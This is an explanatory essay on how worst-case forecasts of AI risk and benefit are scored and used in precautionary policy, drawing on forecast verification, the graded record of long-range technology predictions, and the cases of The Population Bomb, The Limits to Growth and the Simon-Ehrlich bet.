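# Worst-Case Forecasts of AI Risk and Benefit: Their Track Record and Their Use in Precautionary Policy

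## What a worst-case forecast claims and how it is scored

A worst-case forecast is an estimate of how likely an activity is to end in disaster, or of how bad the disaster could be. Engineers make such forecasts about dams and reactors, and epidemiologists make them about new viruses. For artificial intelligence, the forecast is often a single number called P(doom), the probability that AI kills everyone or does damage on that scale. In 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, called 10% "not unreasonable", but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) compares these remarks with forecasts from a project that uses AI systems as forecasters, which give less than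 a 5% chance that AI will kill about a billion people by 2050. That event should be more likely than extinction within a decade, because it is less severe and has a later deadline, yet the AI systems give it a lower probability than Hubinger gives extinction.

A catastrophe is an event that kills a large share of people, such as around a billion, or does comparable damage. Existential risk is narrower and covers only human extinction and any equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

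Governments have to decide what to do while estimates differ. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review guided by over 100 experts, calls this the "evidence dilemma". Acting early may entrench rules that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

### Four forecasts behind AI policy

An argument about restricting AI usually leans on four forecasts at once, and people who make the argument rarely separate them.

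The most familiar worst-case forecast is that AI will do catastrophic harm, either because someone misuses it (to build a biological weapon, for instance) or because people lose control of it.

Another forecast is that safeguards, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests or testing it before release, will fail. The *International AI Safety Report* expects current measures to fail to prevent some incidents, so it gives weight to helping society cope with them. *AI Safety*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, goes further. It argues that safety work does more harm than good if three assumptions hold: AI systems will fail sooner or later, a more powerful system does more damage when it fails, and safety measures let systems grow more powerful before they fail. A forecast that safeguards will fail can therefore count for stricter rules or against safety work altogether,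 depending on what else a person believes.

A third forecast concerns benefits: better medicine, faster science, cheaper education. Some of these have begun to arrive, unevenly, and the forecast is about how large they will get. The fourth is that restricting AI will forfeit them. A RAND team, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, lists the ways this could happen. Compliance costs may favour big firms over startups, rules may block openly shared models, and researchers may drop projects that nobody will ever hear of. (Language models drafted most of the RAND text, with people directing and checking it, so its value is as a map of the arguments more than as fresh evidence.)

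The fourth forecast depends on the third, because a rule can only forfeit benefits that AI would otherwise have brought. It also depends on the rule, since a ban on training large models and a duty to report accidents would forfeit very different amounts. Otherwise the forecasts are fairly independent. For example, a person can consistently expect AI both to cure diseases and to get out of control.

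### What "both directions" means

Any yes-or-no forecast of a disaster has four possible results. Meteorologists have sorted forecasts this way since the 1880s, when J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps issued tornado forecasts for 18 districts. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) gives the counts for the spring of 1884, shown in the table below.

| | Disaster happens | No disaster |
|---|---|---|
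| **Disaster forecast** | Correct warning (28) | False alarm (72) |
| **Safety forecast** | Missed disaster (23) | Correct reassurance (2,680) |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 96.6% of the time. The geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed out that a person who said "no tornado" on all 2,803 occasions would have been right 98.2% of the time. When disasters are rare, the share of correct forecasts depends mostly on how rare they are.

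Finley's forecasts were also unreliable in both directions. Of his 100 tornado warnings, 72 were false alarms, and he missed 23 of the 51 tornado cases. Yet a tornado followed 28% of the warnings and under 1% of the forecasts of no tornado, so a farmer who knew the full record would have been foolish to treat the two the same. Forecasts that are often wrong in both directions can therefore still be well worth listening to. Whether a given set of AI forecasts resembles Finley's in this respect depends on their record.

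The table counts errors but not their consequences. *WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research*, the World Meteorological Organization's guide to checking weather forecasts, says that deliberate over-warning can be justified when missing an event has serious consequences, as with fog at airports. A long run of false alarms may therefore reflect a sensible choice by a forecaster who understood the odds.

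The same two kinds of error occur in all four AI forecasts, one making restriction look better than it is and the other making it look worse.

| Forecast about | Error that favours restriction | Error that favours permission |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic harm | False alarm: experts forecast a disaster and none comes | Missed disaster: experts forecast safety and a disaster comes |
| Safeguards | Critics write off a safeguard and it holds | Safety failure: people trust a safeguard and it gives way |
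| Benefits | Sceptics dismiss a benefit and it arrives | Promoters promise a benefit and it does not arrive |
| Cost of restriction | Regulators expect a rule to cost little and it costs a lot | Opponents expect a rule to cost a lot and it costs little |

### When people act on the warning

Suppose engineers give a dam a 30% chance of failing this winter. The owner lowers the reservoir, and the dam stands. The forecast looks like a false alarm in the table, but it was about a full reservoir, and the owner didn't keep the reservoir full. A warning like this describes what could happen if nothing changes, even when it doesn't state that condition. Once people act on it, the outcome no longer tests it, and the scorer needs other evidence of what would have happened, such as a similar dam whose owner did nothing or a physical model of the wall.

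A forecaster whose predicted disaster does not happen can claim that the warning prevented it. That claim deserves credit only if someone acted in time and on a scale that could have prevented the disaster.

Forecasts of AI risk are harder to interpret because they have no baseline that excludes human action. A reader commenting on a widely discussed essay against AI risk estimates compared AI with asteroids. An astronomer can work out the chance of a strike if nobody tries to deflect the asteroid, and that is the number to use in deciding whether to build a deflector. But AI wouldn't exist without human activity, and companies make their systems more controllable as part of making them sell. A 10% chance of catastrophe might mean 10% if companies carry on as they are, or 10% after governments respond as the forecaster expects, so whether two people give the same number doesn't show whether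 they agree.

Forecasts can also help cause what they predict. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a regular pace. Chip makers came to use it as a shared timetable, and Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". An assurance of safety, by contrast, can become false because people believe it and stop taking the precautions that made it true.

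Forecasts of the benefits lost to restriction have the same gap in their record. If a rule stops a line of research, nobody can count the discoveries that research would have produced. Neither averted disasters nor lost benefits can be observed, and each side of the argument tends to estimate high for the one it emphasizes.

### Probabilities, and what to do without them

Most of the forecasts in dispute are probability forecasts, which give the chance of an event, such as "a 70% chance of rain tomorrow". A single one is hard to call right or wrong, since a dry day is compatible with a 70% chance of rain. People can check calibration over many forecasts by comparing the stated probabilities with how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about one in ten of the days given a 10% chance.

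Forecasters commonly estimate the probability of an event from a reference class, a set of similar past events. An insurer, for example, prices a driver's policy from the accidents of similar drivers in the same city. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that extinction by AI has no usable reference class. People have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these bears on whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it.

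Extinction is also a tail risk, the risk of a rare and extreme outcome. The standard example is an asteroid large enough to wreck world agriculture. The lack of a precedent matters less for asteroids, because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, know how frequency falls as size rises, and can use that to estimate the frequency of larger ones. Nobody has a comparable curve for AI, but the project Harford describes is an attempt at something similar. Its AI forecasters also predict smaller losses, from a thousand deaths upwards, which people can observe and check.

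Economists use the term Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, for situations where the possible outcomes are known but nobody can assign even rough probabilities to them. An example is drawing from an urn of red and black balls with no idea of the mix. Many statisticians reject the category, arguing that anyone made to bet on the urn will reveal a probability by the odds they accept. This shows that a person can always produce a number, but not that the number deserves any weight in setting a law.

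### Scoring a 10% forecast

The two standard scores are simple enough to work by hand. The Brier score takes the stated probability, subtracts 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and squares the result, so that lower is better. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever did happen. It is zero at best and falls without limit. (Some statisticians flip its sign and read it as a penalty.)

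If a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance and it happens, the Brier score is (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 and the log score is ln 0.1 = −2.30. If it does not happen, the Brier score is (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 and the log score is ln 0.9 = −0.105, because the forecaster gave "no event" a 90% chance.

| Stated chance | Brier, event happens | Brier, no event | Log, event happens | Log, no event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
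| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | −2.30 | −0.105 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.0001 | −4.61 | −0.010 |

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that would give forecasters no reason to state anything but their real opinion. If the true chance is q and the forecaster states p, the average score over many such events is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The forecaster controls only the second term, which is zero when p equals q. (Brier's original version adds the errors for "rain" and "no rain", which doubles the figures above.)

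The same formula can leave a large overestimate of a tiny chance almost unpenalized. If the true chance is one in a million and the forecaster says 1%, the estimate is ten thousand times too high, but the average penalty for the error is only about 0.0001. Ordinary luck on other questions affects the score far more, so exposing the error would take an enormous number of forecasts.

It is even harder to judge forecasters by a single event. Suppose an observer thinks the 10% forecaster and the 1% forecaster are equally likely to be right, and then the event does not occur. The 1% forecaster gave this outcome a probability of 0.99, and the 10% forecaster gave it 0.90, a ratio of 1.1 to 1. The observer's confidence in the 1% forecaster should therefore rise only from 50% to about 52%. If the event had occurred, the ratio would have been ten to one in favour of the 10% forecaster. That is much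 stronger evidence, though events with a 1% chance do sometimes occur. If the event is human extinction, nobody would survive to use that stronger evidence, so observers can only ever have the weak evidence that it has not happened.

In practice the evidence from a disaster is weaker than ten to one, because people go looking for whoever predicted it. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, simulated 10,000 outcomes and two forecasters with the same information. One used it as well as anyone could, while the other, the "extremist", added 2.5 to every forecast for no reason. Across all the outcomes, the good forecaster's average error was 0.64 and the extremist's was 2.51. Among only the largest 5% of outcomes, the extremist did better, with an average error of 1.16 compared with 1.35. Forecasters who expect to be judged only after disasters therefore have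 a reason to exaggerate, as *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) also notes.

Gilbert objected to Finley's scoring because, when every day counts equally, a forecaster who never warns scores higher than Finley did. Someone could likewise make the record of AI pessimists, or of AI optimists, look poor largely by choosing which days to count.

### Three claims that people run together

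The general case against these forecasts is that policy should not depend on them because they are unreliable and err in both directions. This applies to forecasts of AI catastrophe, of how safeguards will perform, of great benefits, and of benefits lost to restriction.

People who argue this way tend to conflate three claims: that the forecasts are imprecise, that they are biased in one direction, and that governments should ignore them.

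The published estimates vary widely, so they are clearly imprecise. This imprecision affects a decision only when the range of credible estimates includes the point at which the best policy changes. If a safety test is worth its price at any risk above 0.1%, for example, it is worth running whether the risk is 1% or 10%.

Bias is a stronger claim and needs its own evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI risk estimates are too high. They argue that people who believe AI will change the world are the ones who go into AI research, and that the log score sets no limit on the penalty for assigning zero probability to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster does well to name the top of the range. In a note, they concede that there are also reasons estimates might be too low, but they find these less persuasive. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports errors on the low side. AI did better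 on benchmark tests than forecasters had predicted, and experts had underestimated it by even more. Both can be true, because a person may underestimate how fast AI will improve and still be too pessimistic about its effects. In any case, bias in a known direction is a reason to correct a forecast, which can still be useful.

The third claim, that governments should ignore the numbers, does not follow from either of the other two. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends probabilities as one tool among several, partly because they let the public see which forecasters are repeatedly right. Sarma and colleagues advise treating specific dates as uncertain while still planning around the scenarios.

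Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and they reject restrictions on AI development as unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. The claim that restrictions would likely increase risk is also a forecast about an equally unprecedented situation, and another reader of the essay asked why the uncertainty should not count against that claim too. They answer, in effect, that whoever wants the state to limit people's freedom carries the burden of proof. That principle is respectable, but it comes from political philosophy, not from a forecasting record. Someone who puts the burden on the builders of a dangerous technology can accept everything they say about unreliable numbers and still favour restriction, for instance by using maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

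## The Year 2000: long-range technology forecasts checked afterwards

How much weight to give long-range technology forecasts depends partly on their record, and one of the best-known records is Herman Kahn's. Kahn became known as a nuclear strategist at RAND, originally the US Air Force's research arm, and co-founded the Hudson Institute, a think tank, in 1961. In 1967 he and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which speculated about the next 33 years. It lists 100 technical innovations that they considered "very likely" before the century ended, ranging from business computers and home video recorders to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

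### Grading the hundred innovations

Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts grade the list once the date had passed. According to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, each judge independently marked every item as 1 ("Bingo", a remarkable prediction that had come true), 2 ("Okay", a good prediction that had come true), 3 ("Not Yet"), 4 ("Oops") or 5 ("What?", as in "What were they thinking?"). An item counted as accurate if its average mark was 2 or lower, and about 45% of the items passed. The rule was fairly strict, since an item with seven marks of "Okay" and one of "Not Yet" averaged 2.125 and failed.

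"Direct broadcasts from satellites to home receivers" was one of the four best-rated forecasts, and the judges largely agreed about it. Human hibernation for months or years was one of the four worst-rated. The judges disagreed most about loosely worded forecasts, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit and/or acquiring physical skills", which a new kind of exercise class might or might not satisfy. They also disagreed widely about how many of the 100 forecasts had come true.

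Other graders of the same list reached different totals. Rantanen (2007) counted only about 20 innovations that had happened by 2000. The futurist Andy Hines found that 49% had clearly happened and another 25% had come close. Kahn and Wiener's success rate therefore ranges from about a fifth to about three quarters, depending on who grades the list and whether near misses count.

When Albright sorted the items into nine fields, the forecasts about computers and communication were about 80% correct, while those in every other field were about half right or worse. Albright attributes this to steady trends already present in computing in 1967, with capability rising and cost falling. Cheaper components also let more people experiment, which led to further improvements and kept the trend going. A forecaster could extend these trends and ask what people would build when computing became cheap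 enough.

The explanation is plausible, but Albright arrived at it after seeing the results, and a trend can look steady just before it stops. The programmer Dan Luu cites Alvin Toffler's *Future Shock* (1970), which extrapolated rapid growth in population, economic output and the speed of travel. According to Luu, several of the trends Toffler picked were about to end. Albright's advice to look for sustained trends therefore helps only a forecaster who has a reason besides past data to expect a trend to last.

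Outside electronics, the errors were mostly overestimates of progress. Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, observes that someone who projected the progress of the mid-1960s in materials, transport and medicine would, like the Hudson Institute, have expected far more than happened. Electronics was the one large area where they would have expected too little.

### Three larger studies

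A single book could be unusually good or bad, so other researchers have graded forecasts from many sources. Fye and colleagues (2013) examined technology forecasts for the US Defense Department. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018), written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, extended their method to subjects such as population and the economy. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti 2018) examined predictions about ground warfare in 2020.

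| Study | Forecasts | Horizon | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues | About 300, on technology | From 1 year; over 20 excluded | Event happened near the forecast date | 38–39% up to 10 years, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 435, from 16 documents | 10 years or more | Event happened near the forecast date | 35% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81, on military technology | 20–30 years | Technology existed by 2020, with part marks | Average of 0.76 |

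In the first two studies, "near" meant within 30% of the forecast's length, so a forecast made in 1990 for the year 2000 succeeded if the event came between 1997 and 2003. Both studies came from the same firm, but their results differ for long horizons. Fye and colleagues found that only 14% of forecasts beyond ten years succeeded, while Mullins found 33% for 11 to 20 years and 36% for more than 20. The choice of documents may explain the gap. The wider range of subjects in Mullins's study doesn't, because its technology forecasts succeeded 37% of the time, no worse than the rest.

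Mullins compared the forecasts' 35% success rate with that of blind guessing. Suppose an event is equally likely to fall in any of 59 years. A forecast made t years ahead is allowed an error of 0.3t years on either side, so 1 + 0.6t of those years count as a success, and a guess succeeds with probability (1 + 0.6t)/59. Averaged over horizons from 1 to 36 years, this gives 21%, well below the forecasts' 35%.

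But the allowance grows with the horizon. By the same formula, guessing would succeed 12% of the time for a 10-year forecast and 35% of the time for a 33-year forecast, the span of *The Year 2000*. Mullins's 10-year forecasts succeeded 34% of the time, nearly three times the rate for guessing. The forecasts of more than 20 years succeeded 36% of the time, compared with 23% to 38% for guessing. So the finding that long forecasts were as accurate as shorter ones is due in good part to a rule that becomes easier to satisfy as the horizon lengthens.

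The comparison between methods is more reliable. Forecasts from quantitative trends succeeded 48% of the time, against 16% for forecasts from expert judgement, a difference that fits Albright's explanation. Nearly all the expert forecasts came from one 1964 RAND study, however, so the low figure may reflect that study more than experts in general. Mullins also concludes that long-range forecasts are as likely to be too early as too late, but that result covers only the 236 forecasts that eventually came true. It leaves out 187 others, many of which were too early if the events ever happen.

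Kott and Perconti's score of 0.76 looks far better, mainly because they asked an easier question. A technology counted if, by 2020, any developed country had a fully tested prototype, a product on sale or an experimental system in use; it did not have to arrive near a particular date. Ten senior US Army scientists graded the statements and could give half marks. Kott and Perconti had already dropped statements that were too vague to assess and turned hedged ones ("it is possible, if...") into flat assertions. They also report that 81% of the statements were at least half right and 89% pointed to a promising line of research.

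Their results also show the split that Albright found. Forecasts about sensing, command and cyber warfare averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. The lowest group, weapons fired at visible targets, averaged 0.50, partly because the sources contradicted each other. One forecast put an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft by 2020 and another said that no aircraft or ground vehicle would carry one, so at least one of them had to fail.

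### Why the scores teach less than they seem to

Muehlhauser, who commissioned Mullins's study, later surveyed this line of research for Open Philanthropy and found it "difficult to learn much of value" from it. One reason is vague wording. A 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988 is hard to check because nobody said how accurate a reliable forecast had to be, whereas a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easy to check. Mullins's team could establish the outcome of only 435 of the 761 forecasts they tried to check, and about four in ten of those needed at least moderate interpretation. One was that soldiers would have a "lightweight, rocket-type personnel armament" by 1984, although the bazooka had entered service in 1942.

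Most forecasters also gave no probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration. Kahn and Wiener came closer than most to giving a number. They wrote that for each of their 100 main items one could find responsible opinion arguing a "great likelihood", and that they would probably agree with 90–95% of these estimates. They then added 25 "less likely" possibilities, calling them even-money bets "give or take a factor of five". Muehlhauser took this to mean odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between 17% and 83%, and inferred that they considered the main 100 more than roughly 83% likely.

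If they gave each item a 90% chance and 45% came true, their average Brier score was 0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81, or 0.45. Saying 50% every time would have scored 0.25, which is much better. Muehlhauser therefore calls them hugely overconfident. That judgment is open to some doubt, because they also wrote in the book that they were not trying to predict any particular aspect of the future.

The difficulty of the forecasts also matters, because a forecaster can build up an excellent record by predicting only what everyone expects. Nobody in 1967 polled other experts on the same 100 innovations, so nobody can now say how many of the successes were obvious at the time. In his survey for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser also finds Mullins's guessing baseline unconvincing. He adds that forecasters had little reason to be careful, because the people who ran these exercises seldom planned to check the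 answers.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock's studies of political experts avoided most of these faults by using precise questions and stated probabilities. But the "long-term" results he published in 2005 mostly concerned events three to five years ahead. The same Open Philanthropy survey found a smaller decline in accuracy than people often imply when they cite these results as proof that experts do no better than chance beyond five years.

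### Karnofsky and Luu on the same record

Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, takes a more favourable view in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. He was answering people who dismiss forecasts about advanced AI because they think past futurists did badly. He asked a research firm, Arb Research, to collect predictions from the nonfiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. All three are famous for their fiction, so he could not be accused of choosing them for their successful forecasts.

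Arb sorted the predictions into three groups: right, wrong, and ambiguous or near miss. Excluding the third group, Asimov was right 44% of the time, Clarke 47% and Heinlein 32%, mostly at horizons of 30 years or more. Asimov and Clarke each got about half of their difficult predictions right. For example, Asimov wrote in 1964 that by 2014 people would use a telephone's screen to study documents and read books. Heinlein got one of his 17 difficult predictions right. Karnofsky considers Kahn and Wiener's 45% consistent with these results. In his view, futurists are often right about 40–50% of the time on interesting questions, and they look foolish mainly when they claim to be sure.

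Luu graded well-known futurists from a Wikipedia list and gave Patrick Dixon 10%, Ray Kurzweil 7% and Michio Kaku 3%. In an appendix, Luu accuses Karnofsky of rounding up. Luu argues that near misses should count as misses, and that Arb gave full credit to statements that predicted nothing definite, such as the claim that the computer's power to foster creativity "may well be utilized to its fullest".

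The first objection can easily be tested by counting every ambiguous prediction and near miss as wrong, which is harsher than Luu proposes. Asimov's score then falls to 35%, Clarke's to 40% and Heinlein's to 28%. These figures are still several times higher than Luu's, and Luu accepts that the three writers did better than the futurists on the Wikipedia list. The rest of the gap must come from who made the predictions and how literally the grader read them.

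Kurzweil's measured accuracy depends heavily on how his predictions are judged. An associate of his claimed 86% accuracy for one list of predictions, while Luu graded the same list and found 7%. For a different set of 105 predictions about 2019, volunteers voted on how true each one was. Of all their votes, 12% were "true", but when Luu averaged the votes on each prediction, only three of the 105 came out as true.

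Karnofsky asks whether a thoughtful person's surprising forecast has a fair chance of being roughly right, which is enough for deciding whether to prepare for a technology. Luu asks whether the forecast came true as written, which matters more to anyone who would write its date into law. Luu also points out that Kurzweil's successes were mostly tame predictions, such as wider use of cochlear implants, so fewer than 7% of his bold ones came true. This is a good answer to the usual defence that a low score is respectable for someone so bold.

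Karnofsky and Luu disagree about AI for a related reason. Karnofsky expects today's AI forecasters to do better than the science-fiction writers because they work harder and state probabilities. Luu replies that a probability adds little when the key input is a guess, and puts more trust in deep knowledge of the subject. The accurate forecasters in Luu's essay have that knowledge, but Luu picked them from memory, which favours people with memorable successes.

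### Devices and their consequences

Most of the technology forecasts in these studies concern whether a device would exist. How people will use a device seems harder to foresee, and Arb's grades give a rough idea of the difference. Asimov was right in 11 of 15 clear cases about what technology would be able to do, Clarke in 85 of 167 and Heinlein in 14 of 34. In the remaining predictions, about how technology would interact with the economy or culture, Asimov was right in 12 of 37, Clarke in 44 of 110 and Heinlein in 5 of 26. All three writers did worse on this second group, and Asimov's success rate fell from 73% to 32%.

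A forecaster can get the technology right and the consequence wrong. Luu notes that Dixon foresaw cheaper telephone lines but wrongly concluded that homes would have a great many of them. Kay wrote in 1998 that automated grocery stores were feasible but that people did not want them.

The record contains almost no disasters. Kott and Perconti excluded nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from their study. They also did not count technologies that appeared without anyone forecasting them, an omission they consider serious because a country that fails to foresee a weapon may face a "catastrophic surprise". Mullins's sample contained no forecasts that something would not happen before a given date. These studies therefore provide far more evidence about predictions that failed to come true than about disasters that forecasters missed.

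*The Year 2000* discussed some extreme outcomes outside its list of innovations. According to *The Shape of Tomorrow*, Time's review of the book, Kahn and Wiener thought as many as 50 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1990s and saw a real possibility of atomic war between small states. When the decade ended, fewer than ten countries had nuclear weapons and no such war had happened. But they had said only that these outcomes were possible, and Albright's judges graded only the innovations, so neither forecast affects the 45% figure.

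## The Population Bomb and The Limits to Growth: predicted disasters that did not come on schedule

The graders of *The Year 2000* mostly assessed forecasts about devices, but two bestsellers from the same period forecast disasters. Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) warned of mass famine within a decade. *The Limits to Growth* (1972), by Donella Meadows and three colleagues, used a computer model to argue that growth in population and industry would end in collapse. The computer scientist Ben Recht, in *The Doom Franchise* (2026), treats both as precursors of today's forecasts of AI doom, though Recht sees AI scenarios more as companies' plans than as forecasts. Ehrlich's deadline passed long ago, but the deadline in *The Limits to Growth* is still decades away.

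### What Ehrlich predicted

Ehrlich was a Stanford biologist known among specialists for his work on butterflies until *The Population Bomb* sold millions of copies and made him a celebrity, according to Smithsonian Magazine. The book opens with the claim that "the battle to feed all of humanity is over". Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s despite any crash programmes, and that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world death rate. A few months earlier, he had predicted famines over a longer period, between 1970 and 1985, in an article reported in the Montreal Gazette's *American Scientist Sees Millions Dying of Hunger* (1967). In the book's revised edition of 1971, he changed the dates to the 1970s and 1980s.

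Ehrlich is less certain later in the 1968 text than on its first page, which flatly predicts famine. He describes a debate between optimists and pessimists, who expect massive famines by the early 1980s at the latest. Most of the evidence seems to him to favour the pessimists, so he concludes that "we should plan on the assumption that they are correct". This is advice about planning, which a person could follow while thinking famine quite unlikely.

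Ehrlich also sketched three scenarios for the next fifteen years, all of them worse than what happened. He called them "just possibilities, not predictions". Two end in nuclear war. In the third, the most optimistic, as many as half a billion people starve, and he challenged readers to write a more optimistic one.

Ehrlich's claims about India are the easiest to check because he took them from specialists who gave figures. Raymond Ewell could not see how India could feed 200 million more people by 1980, a remark later writers often credit to Ehrlich himself. Louis Bean gave two-to-one odds that Indian grain production would stay between 88 and 96 million tons for the next two or three years. According to India's official statistics, farmers grew 94 million tonnes in 1968–69, 99.5 million in 1969–70 and 108 million in 1970–71. By 1980 the country had added roughly 175 million people and was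 feeding them, though many badly.

### Famine after 1968

Bangladesh, Ethiopia and Cambodia all had terrible famines in the 1970s, but the worldwide toll fell. Human Progress' *Famines kill far fewer people today than they did in the past* cites figures from Our World in Data showing that famines commonly killed over 10 million people a decade until the 1960s, and that the number has since dropped to about one to two million. These are minimum figures that leave out famines with fewer than 100,000 deaths, and Our World in Data's *Deaths from famines by region and decade* (2025) warns that the true toll was probably higher. But for Ehrlich's forecast to have been right, the true toll would have to be about a hundred times higher. The World Peace Foundation's *Historical Trends in Famine Mortality* puts all famine deaths over the past 150 years at about 140 million, fewer than Ehrlich expected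 in ten years.

In 2009 Ehrlich suggested that 200 to 300 million people had died of hunger since 1968. An encyclopedia article on *The Population Bomb* objects that this covers forty years, not the ten or twenty he had allowed. His later figure also works out at about five to seven million deaths a year. In 1968 he had put the existing annual toll at three and a half million or more, and had cited an estimate of five million a year for Indian children alone. So by his own numbers, chronic hunger killed roughly as many people each year as before, though the world had many more people, and the new age of famine did not begin. The world death rate fell, although he had said it would rise.

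### How World3 works

*The Limits to Growth* makes a more careful argument than *The Population Bomb*. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) wrote it for the Club of Rome, an international group of scientists, officials and business people. According to the Club of Rome's *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse* (2021), the team's model, World3, grew out of system dynamics, a method that the MIT professor Jay Forrester created for simulating how quantities affect each other over time.

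World3 tracks five main global quantities from 1900 to 2100: population, industrial output, food, non-renewable resources and pollution. At each step, the computer calculates how fast each quantity is changing, given the current levels of the others, and then updates them all.

Two loops in the model drive growth. More people have more children, who later have children themselves, and factories produce machines that go into more factories. Other loops hold growth back. Machines wear out, and industry uses up resources and gives off pollution, which after a delay lowers crop yields and shortens lives. Food production depends on land and on the fertiliser and machinery that industry supplies.

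For the standard run, Meadows and colleagues assumed that the relationships of the previous seventy years would continue, and that the world had enough resources in 1970 to last 250 years at that year's rate of use. Collapse follows from the rising cost of getting at what is left. In simplified form, industrial capital grows each year by

s(1 − f)/3 − 1/14

where s is the share of industrial output that goes back into new industrial capital and f is the share of capital tied up in obtaining resources. The 3 means that three dollars of capital yield one dollar of output a year, and the 14 is the average life of a machine in years.

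Suppose s is 35%. While resources are plentiful, f is 5% in the model, and capital grows by 3.9% a year. When only 30% of the resources remain, f rises to 50%, and capital shrinks by 1.3% a year. Industry can no longer replace machines as fast as they wear out. Farming loses its fertiliser and hospitals lose their supplies. Population keeps rising for a while, because so many people are young, and then falls as the death rate climbs. In the standard run, industrial output starts to fall early in the twenty-first century, and population follows some decades later.

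Doubling the model's resources doesn't prevent collapse, because growth then continues for longer until pollution ends it. The model reaches a steady state only when the modellers limit births and industrial investment and also add technologies that save resources and cut pollution.

### Scenarios that readers took for forecasts

Meadows and colleagues warned that their graphs showed only how the system tends to behave and did not give exact predictions for particular years. Their one real forecast was that if growth continued unchanged, the world would reach its limits within a hundred years, most probably with a sudden and uncontrollable decline. The hundred years end in 2072, so it is too early to check this forecast.

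Critics have often accused *The Limits to Growth* of predicting that oil would run out by about 1992. The date comes from a table of how long known reserves would last. At the 1970 rate of use, known oil reserves would have lasted 31 years. If use grew by 3.9% a year, they would have lasted ln(1 + 0.039 × 31)/0.039, or about 20 years. With the same growth and reserves five times as large, the table gives 50 years.

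The arithmetic is correct, but known reserves are only what companies have found so far. Companies have little reason to search for oil that nobody will need for fifty years, so known reserves are more like a working inventory than a total supply. Readers who turned the calculation into a date for running out ignored future discoveries, whereas Meadows and colleagues had at least allowed for them in the next column.

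### Comparing World3 with the data

*Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel and colleagues, 2023) reports that Graham Turner compared the model with thirty years of data in 2008 and forty years in 2012, and that the standard run fitted best both times.

In *Update to limits to growth*, Herrington (2021) later tested four scenarios with a newer version of the model and got a different answer. Two scenarios fitted the data best: one with twice the resources, in which pollution causes a collapse, and one with rapid technological progress, in which growth stops and milder declines follow. The scenario in which society deliberately stabilises itself fitted worst. Herrington concludes that growth may halt within about a decade and that it is almost, but not yet, too late to change course. This does not show that collapse is coming, because one of the two best-fitting scenarios contains no collapse.

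Herrington also reports that the differences between scenarios were rarely big and sometimes insignificant. This limits all of these comparisons, because the scenarios share a history and diverge mainly in the future, so data up to 2020 can do little to distinguish them. A good fit shows that the model gets the growth phase roughly right, as many simpler models would, but its surprising prediction of collapse remains untested.

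Nebel and colleagues adjusted the model's parameters to match recent data and still got overshoot and collapse, with the peaks somewhat later than in the 1972 version. They kept the model's structure, and refitting can't correct for anything that structure leaves out. A newsletter post, *Limits to Growth Update*, describes another recent evaluation with a similar result, in which the original projections had the right direction but the changes come later and more gradually.

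### The bet on five metals

The economist Julian Simon thought the structure left out the effect of prices. When a material becomes scarce, its price rises, and people look for more of it, use less, or switch to something else. In 1980 he offered to bet that raw materials would get cheaper, and he let Ehrlich choose which ones. Ehrlich and two colleagues picked copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and bought $200 worth of each on paper. If the bundle cost more in 1990, after inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if it cost less, Ehrlich would pay. World population grew by about 800 million over the decade, but the bundle lost more than half its value, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

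The result depends heavily on the starting year, though people still cite it as proof that ingenuity beats scarcity. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009), in *Luck or Skill*, traced the price of the same bundle from 1900 to 2007 and found that Ehrlich would have won most such bets, by a wide margin. Metal prices were high in 1980, after a decade of oil shocks and inflation, so it was a good time to bet that they would fall. The terms were also risky for Simon. Emmett and Grabowski (2022), in *Better lucky than good*, treat the bet as a short sale, in which Simon sold the metals in 1980 and had to buy them back in 1990. He could win at most $1,000, but his possible loss had no limit.

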